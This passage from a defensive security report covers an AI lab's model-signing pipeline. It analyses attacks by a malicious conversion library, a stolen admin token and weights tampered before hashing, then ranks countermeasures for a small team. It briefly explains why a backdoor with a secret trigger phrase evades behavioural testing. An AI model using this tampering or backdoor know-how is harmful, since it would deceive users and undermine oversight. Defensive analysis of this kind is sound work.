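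### First attack: malicious code in the build job

In the first attack, a new version of the conversion library contains a credential stealer, which runs during the build and reads everything the job can read.

It finds no signing key, HSM password or upload token. It can take the credential for reading the trained weights and might copy the unreleased model, which would be a serious loss but not a signing attack. To limit this, the laboratory can block the job's outgoing connections except to the few addresses the job needs. GitHub was testing a firewall for its runners in July 2026, but it could only log outgoing traffic, not block it, so the laboratory would need its own filter.

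The malware could next save a second, tampered model and try to get it signed, but the signing service would reject it because its digest is not in the plan.

A patient attacker would ignore the credentials and alter the weights during conversion, before anyone has hashed or tested them. The design would treat the altered weights as genuine, which leads to the third attack.

### Second attack: a stolen administrator token

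In the second attack, an attacker steals a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the laboratory's organisation, as happened to LiteLLM. The attacker can then switch off branch protection, rewrite the release workflow and delete the records of its runs.

If the attacker makes the workflow build from a lookalike repository, the signing service rejects the build because its provenance lists the wrong source. If the attacker puts malicious code in the real repository, the build fails the same source check because its commit differs from the one in the plan. The attacker cannot change the plan, which is stored outside GitHub, or use the token to approve the release, because approval requires two hardware authenticators.

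The attacker might instead add a malicious commit before the engineers choose which commit to release. If the engineers don't notice it, they will put it in the plan themselves. SLSA's Source Track addresses this problem with requirements for recording how each commit entered the repository, including whether branch protection was active and whether the change met the review rules. The signing service could require such a record and reject any commit pushed while protection was off. A malicious commit that got through normal review would still pass this check.

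The result is worse if the stolen token belongs to the signing service's administrator, because an attacker could then act alone to remove the approval rule and request a signature. The monitor would report the extra signature, but only after the attacker had it. The laboratory should therefore require two hardware approvals to change the service's rules, as it does for a release.

### Third attack: weights altered before hashing

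In the third attack, the conversion library changes some of the weights while it writes the files. The code comes from the right repository at the planned commit, and the expected builder runs it. The altered files behave normally in the engineers' tests, and the engineers record the digest.

Every later check then succeeds. The two engineers approve the digest they recorded, the HSM signs it, and the monitor detects only the planned signature. As a result, users receive a tampered model with a valid signature.

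To catch it, the laboratory needs to compare the release with the weights that came out of training. Following CoSAI's advice to sign early, it can hash and sign the original weights on the training system, before the conversion library changes them. This gives the laboratory a trustworthy original, but it cannot tell from the digests alone whether the weights were tampered with during conversion, because a normal conversion also changes the files.

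If the conversion only rearranges the weights into another file format, the numbers should stay the same. The laboratory can write a short program that compares every number in the original and converted files, which would reveal even one altered weight. The program should run on a machine that took no part in the build, and it must not use the conversion library. Reading both copies, 280 gigabytes in total, takes 140 seconds at 2 gigabytes per second.

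The comparison is harder if the release is quantized, because quantization deliberately changes the weights. Someone has to repeat the conversion from the original weights and compare the results byte for byte. This works only if the laboratory has recorded the build details that Liu and Tsai found missing from popular quantized models. The second conversion should also use a different program or an older version of the library, in case the current version is malicious.

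Neither comparison helps if the attacker changed the model during training, because the signed original already contains the change. The laboratory can then only test the model's behaviour. Such tests may reveal general damage, such as a drop in benchmark scores, but they are poor at detecting a change that takes effect only when a user enters a particular phrase.

For example, suppose the trigger is three words in a fixed order, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion such phrases. If the laboratory tests 100,000 of them at random, it has a 1 in 10 million chance of finding the trigger.

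Tests by another organisation might find something the laboratory missed. CoSAI's approach lets other parties attach their own signed claims about a model, so an outside evaluator could publish results that users can trace to that evaluator. But the results would cover only the prompts the evaluator tried, which would probably not include the secret phrase.

### What a small team should do first

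A three-person team may not be able to build all of this. The ranking below assumes the team releases a model about once a month. The costs are rough estimates.

| Rank | Measure | Incidents in which it could have helped | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the signing key from the pipeline, repositories and build provider | HashiCorp (both), OpenAI (both), possibly GitHub | A day and a hardware token |
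| 2 | Revoke old and exposed credentials | Ultralytics, LiteLLM in October | A day, then an hour a month |
| 3 | Sign on a separate machine after a second person checks the digest | Adobe, Ultralytics, TanStack, LiteLLM in October | An hour per release |
| 4 | Wait a week before installing new packages, and lock their hashes | PyTorch, OpenAI (both) | Slower updates |
| 5 | Compare the released weights with the originals | None of the twelve | A few days to write the program |
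| 6 | Monitor signatures against the release plan | Adobe, Ultralytics, TanStack, LiteLLM in October | A few days, then regular attention |
| 7 | Run the full signing service with an HSM | Adobe, LiteLLM in October | Weeks, then regular maintenance |

**The signing key is the first thing to move** because its theft does the most lasting damage and the team can usually move it in a day. GitHub similarly calls removing long-lived credentials from the pipeline the "number one thing you can do". GitHub sells the pipeline service that replaces these credentials, but the incidents support its advice.

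Sigstore would also remove the stored key. But for a team that releases once a month, a hardware token kept by an engineer is probably better, because nothing can sign while the token is unplugged.

**Revocation comes second** because it takes little effort and teams often fail to finish it. Mascellino (2026), in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*, reports that GitGuardian found 474 leaked keys that still worked, some of which gave administrator access. The keys belong to GitHub Apps, which are automated integrations with their own permissions.

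The team should test every revocation by trying to log in with the old credential. This takes a minute, and it would have shown LiteLLM in May that its master key still worked. Since June, enterprises have been able to revoke all of a user's GitHub credentials at once, but GitHub's tools could not have cancelled LiteLLM's master key, which belonged to LiteLLM's own Agent Platform. The team's list of credentials has to include those for the release pipeline and experimental tools, and employees' personal tokens.

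**Separate signing comes third** because it gives the team most of the protection of the larger design without adding a service to maintain. An engineer keeps one laptop for signing, installs only the signing tool on it and copies the tested files there. A second engineer reads the recorded digest aloud from another computer before the first touches the token. An attacker who controls the pipeline can still produce a bad model but can't get it signed through the pipeline alone.

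This measure would have helped in more of these incidents than revocation would have. It ranks lower because the team has to repeat it for every release, and because an old signing key that still works would let a thief bypass the laptop.

**The delay for new packages** takes only minutes to set up, so the team may as well add it on the first day. It ranks fourth because the first three measures limit what malicious code can do even if that code stays hidden longer than the delay.

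Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, has waited until a new version is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security updates. That delay would have been long enough to avoid the malicious Axios and TanStack versions. It doesn't apply to packages installed by hand, so engineers also need to set a delay in their package manager. GitHub also announced in June that version 12 of npm would stop running packages' installation scripts by default. This helps against malware like TanStack's, which ran on installation, but not against malware like `torchtriton`, which ran only when a program imported it.

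**The weight comparison** would not have changed any of the twelve incidents, since none involved altered weights. It still ranks above monitoring because it catches an attack that everything else on the list misses, and because a signature on altered weights is what a capable attacker would most want. A team that only changes file formats could reasonably move it up to third. A team that quantizes its models may have to postpone the comparison until it can reproduce its own conversions.

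**Monitoring** is less useful to this team than to a larger one, because a simple USB token may not log its signatures. The team should at least record each release and its digest somewhere its GitHub accounts cannot edit. If it signs with Sigstore instead of a token, monitoring should move up to third, because the pipeline can sign without a person and the public log may be the only evidence of misuse.

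**The signing service comes last** because a neglected one could be worse than none. It has its own administrators, software updates and passwords, and an attacker who takes control of it can sign anything. If a team releases once a month, two engineers can do the same checks by hand with a laptop.

That changes if the team starts releasing daily. Engineers who have to fetch a laptop every afternoon would soon want to relax the manual rule, as LiteLLM did, so the team should build the service before that happens.
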